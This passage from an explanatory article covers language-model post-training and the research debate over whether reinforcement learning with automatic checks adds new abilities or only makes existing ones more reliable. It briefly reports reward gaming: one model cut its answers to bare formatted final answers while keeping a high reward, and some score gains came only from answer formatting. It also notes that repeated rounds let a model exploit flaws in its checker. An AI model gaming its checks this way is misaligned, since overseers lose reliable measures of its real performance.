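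However, preference training may not be the main reason that later training makes writing more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories at every stage of training. They measured how predictable each story was to a base model from the other family. After later training, stories were 24 to 25 percent less surprising per token in one family and 7 to 9 percent less in the other. Almost all of the drop came from training on example answers, and direct preference optimization added nothing to it. Some of the drop is probably an improvement, because incoherence can make a base model's stories surprising.

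A model that imitates example answers written by older models could pick up a style that raters favored in those models, before it is trained on any ratings itself. The example answers used for Olmo 3 came largely from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and several GPT models, all of which had been through later training of their own. Nobody seems to have tested for this effect by training the same model on examples written only by people.

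Going back to the base model would make the stories more varied, but it would not make each one better to read. When Karouzos and colleagues had the three lines of Olmo 3 write fiction, 16 stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones. For the Think and Instruct models, the figure was about 2.6. But another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

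## Reinforcement learning with automatic checking

Raters can't reliably reward a correct answer that they can't recognize. For some tasks, a program can judge answers instead, by comparing a final answer with a known solution, running code against tests or checking every step of a formal proof. Training on the results of these checks can make a correct answer more probable even if few people wrote it. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

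### Sample, check and adjust

The model writes several answers to each problem. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less probable. People still choose most of the problems and supply the solutions or tests, but nobody has to read the answers.

GRPO, a common method, compares each answer with the others in its group:

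advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises an answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 ten times and is right four times. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. If only one answer in ten were right, its advantage would be 3, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. Like RLHF with well-informed raters, this method works on questions where most writers share a mistake.

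If all ten answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that this tends to happen on the hardest problems, where the model most needs to learn something new.

In the RLHF example, the KL penalty limited the ideal model to 83 percent accuracy on 17 × 24. Some developers leave this penalty out when they train on automatic checks. Without it, the ideal model answers 408 every time.

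A checking program can only reward what it measures. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a long training run in which the average response to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9. The model had learned to print only the final answer in the required format, and its reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems.

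### Evidence that training mainly improves reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after this training. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version, with 128 attempts at each.

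For example, suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving any problem on a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. On the first attempt, the trained model solves 60 percent of the problems and the base model about 5 percent. After 64 attempts at each problem, the base model has solved about 96 percent of them and the trained model still only 60 percent.

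Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this within a single training run. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. One likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so strengthening its usual approach can weaken a rare one needed for another problem. Raising the trained model's temperature to restore variety reversed only part of this drop.

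The researchers also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new. On a set of hard contest problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. In a check of only two problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers probabilities as high as those of its own more typical answers.

In these experiments, training a small model to imitate a stronger one expanded the set of problems it could solve, while training with rewards alone did not. The small model, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

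In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the paper that tested power sampling, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on 120 AIME contest problems. They also built a hybrid of the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, the software used the trained model's choice.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
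|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The hybrid took only about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model, but in the main experiment it recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in first-attempt accuracy. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model pauses to check its work, cut accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. So most of the gain came from a small number of choices that depended on the problem.

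At 256 attempts, the hybrid beat the trained model by a statistically significant margin, though the hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices that were not apparent from its own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof that training created solutions the base model could never produce.

Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. A single sample was right 23.5 percent of the time, so this result is not very surprising. The original model could already solve these problems, but greedy decoding picked wrong answers.

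Some of the apparent improvement in a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, came only from better formatting. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular tag, and a short training run raised the score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. When Du and colleagues counted correct answers with or without the tag, accuracy rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Much longer training raised it to 40.8 percent, so the model did eventually get better at mathematics.

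### Evidence that training adds abilities

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) controlled what the models learned before reinforcement learning. The researchers taught them individual operations on strings of letters but withheld combinations of those operations. For example, if g removes the first letter of a word and f reverses the word, f(g(x)) turns "table" into "elba". Reinforcement learning taught the models to perform the withheld combinations, and they could then apply this skill in new settings. Memorization is an unlikely explanation because the researchers chose which combinations the models saw.

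*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes agents built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air that search for information before they answer. One agent wrote reports on biomedical questions, and an automatic grader scored them by how many key points from reference answers they contained. Three rounds of reinforcement learning raised its average score from 66.0 to 85.0, compared with 79.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The better of two reports from the trained agent outscored the best of 16 from the original model.

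Another KARL agent learned to identify a person or thing from a list of clues. The original model had failed some questions in all 16 attempts. Given 16 attempts at each of those questions, the trained agent solved 37.2 percent of them at least once. The researchers had left those questions out of training, so the agent couldn't have memorized their answers.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called pass@(k,T), which varies both the number of attempts, k, and the number of searches allowed in each attempt, T. The number of searches matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. One search per attempt isn't enough for such questions, however many attempts the agent gets.

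The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 new two-step questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Model | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original model | 77 |
| Trained to imitate experts | 73 |
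| Trained with reinforcement learning | 81 |

On the first attempt, the original model scored 36.3 percent, slightly higher than the 33.5 percent for the model trained with reinforcement learning. With more attempts, the model trained with reinforcement learning moved ahead, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

This is weak evidence of new ability, though. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because reinforcement learning did better on nine questions and imitation on one, a result with about a 2 percent probability by the same measure. The imitating model had also become repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried an average of about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the original model and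 46 for the one trained on rewards. Zhai and colleagues still describe the effect of reinforcement learning as reweighting, because it mostly shifted probability toward strategies the original model already used.

Cai and colleagues tried to deal with groups in which every answer fails. They first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the researchers trained the weaker model on those solutions before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times with each of five models.

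On three sets of math problems, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before the curriculum, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. Afterwards, the models succeeded in 226 of those cases but failed in 38 where they had succeeded before.

The curriculum also gave the weaker model a stronger model's solutions to imitate, so it doesn't test the effect of rewards alone. Some of the starting scores are also oddly low. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved only 15.2 percent of one problem set on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8 percent. Some of the gain may therefore have come from answers that were easier to grade, as it did in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

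### What counting solved problems can't settle

Both sides rely on counting the problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, and lucky guesses can inflate that count. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. Of 25 such grade-school problems solved by the base model, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's success on the problems they checked. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a good set of tests.

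A model can fail every attempt at a question that it is able to solve. If it solves a question 5 percent of the time, it has a 44 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row. It has a 56 percent chance of solving the question at least once in the next 16 attempts, even without training. The KARL agent might have solved some of its newly solved questions this way. Sixteen attempts are also few compared with the tens or hundreds that the base models often needed to catch up in the work by Yue and colleagues.

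Saying that a base model "could already" produce a solution can mean very little. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picked tokens completely at random would eventually produce a correct proof. Their argument is stronger than that because the base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts. But if a base model would need a trillion attempts to produce a solution, a model that produces it reliably has, in practice, gained an ability.

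### When combining skills works

Attempts to teach combinations of skills have had mixed results:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models good at separate math skills, with accuracy often above 69 percent, but that they usually failed when a problem needed two skills together.
- Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that models learned to combine remembered facts with new information, but only after they had mastered each skill separately.
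- In *Select and Improve* (2026), even that was not enough. Models that had seen some two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the separate skills but had seen no combinations did not improve.

Qu argues that such results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started from different states. Qu describes three cases. In the first, amplification, a model already produces complete solutions often enough for training to find and reinforce them. For example, it might answer 17 × 24 correctly 40 percent of the time. A composition-limited model has the necessary skills but rarely combines them. It might be able to work out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and to add, but almost never do all three in one answer. An acquisition-limited model lacks one of the skills, such as addition, and first needs to learn it from examples or other training.

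To test this, Qu gave three small models different preparation and then the same reinforcement learning. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, with 10 counting as 0. Applying F and then G to 40817 gives 08174 and then 38174. Each test problem combined two to four operations and used both F and G. The table shows first-attempt accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

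| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma then learned the combinations. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Those rare successes seem to have been enough to start the process.

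A hundred combined examples were enough preparation for the other two models to start learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved at least once in 64 attempts from 7 to 32 percent. Under pass@k, this would count as new ability, even though the training reinforced successes the model already had.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result on problems that combine four operations on strings. Accuracy stayed below 3 percent with reinforcement learning alone. Training on examples of combinations brought it to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent.

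Qu's account explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that could already solve the problems occasionally, so training made them more reliable. Yuan and colleagues tested models that had the individual skills but had not learned to combine them. These models may have succeeded by chance often enough to learn, while the models in *Select and Improve* did not.

The evidence that separate skills are worth measuring on their own is weaker. Models that had learned only F and then saw 300 combined examples also improved with reinforcement learning, to between 17 and 40 percent, although they still failed almost every test of G alone. Qu concedes that the experiments don't establish that measuring the separate skills predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. All three models are small and the task is artificial, so it is also unclear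 how well the three cases describe research mathematics, where nobody can list the necessary skills in advance.

### How repeated rounds move away from the starting text

A model's output can become very different from human text because each round of training samples from the model that the previous round improved. In the RLHF example with β at 0.5, training multiplied the odds of a right answer by 7.39. If the KL penalty is measured from the latest model at the start of each round, the odds grow by that factor every time. A solution with a starting probability of one in a million would reach 7 in a million after one round, 2 percent after five, 55 percent after seven and 98 percent after nine. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the probability would stay at 7 in a million.

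This calculation assumes that training can find the solution, which often requires progress on easier problems first. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, too rarely to learn from that problem alone. But it would solve two-step problems 1 percent of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on those raised its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it would solve the ten-step problem 35 percent of the time, without anyone having written the solution.

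The curriculum by Cai and colleagues worked similarly. Before each round, they sampled the improved model again to find its new limits. Over three rounds, the share of training problems it could never solve shrank. The KARL researchers also used improved agents to write new training questions. Their biomedical agent's score rose in all three rounds, with no sign of leveling off.

Each round of training may remove some of the variety that the next one needs, and it gives the model another chance to exploit any flaw in the checking program. The process works only where reliable checks exist, which is one reason models have improved so much faster at mathematics and programming than at fiction.

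### Proofs that no training text contained

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that no one had written before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous prize problem asks whether their solutions can break down. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

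The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) reports that on November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, written with a great deal of help from AI. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the related Euler equations. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

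If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea behind OpenAI's proof. But the finished proof was not in any training text, so systems built from text predictors can go beyond the text they learned from.

These results don't show what a base model can do by itself. OpenAI's agents could try many approaches in parallel, and a computer could reject faulty proofs. Models like theirs are also trained extensively after learning to predict text. People chose the problem, and in the November work they collaborated closely with the AI. To find out how much text prediction contributed, researchers would have to run the same search with a base model and compare the results.
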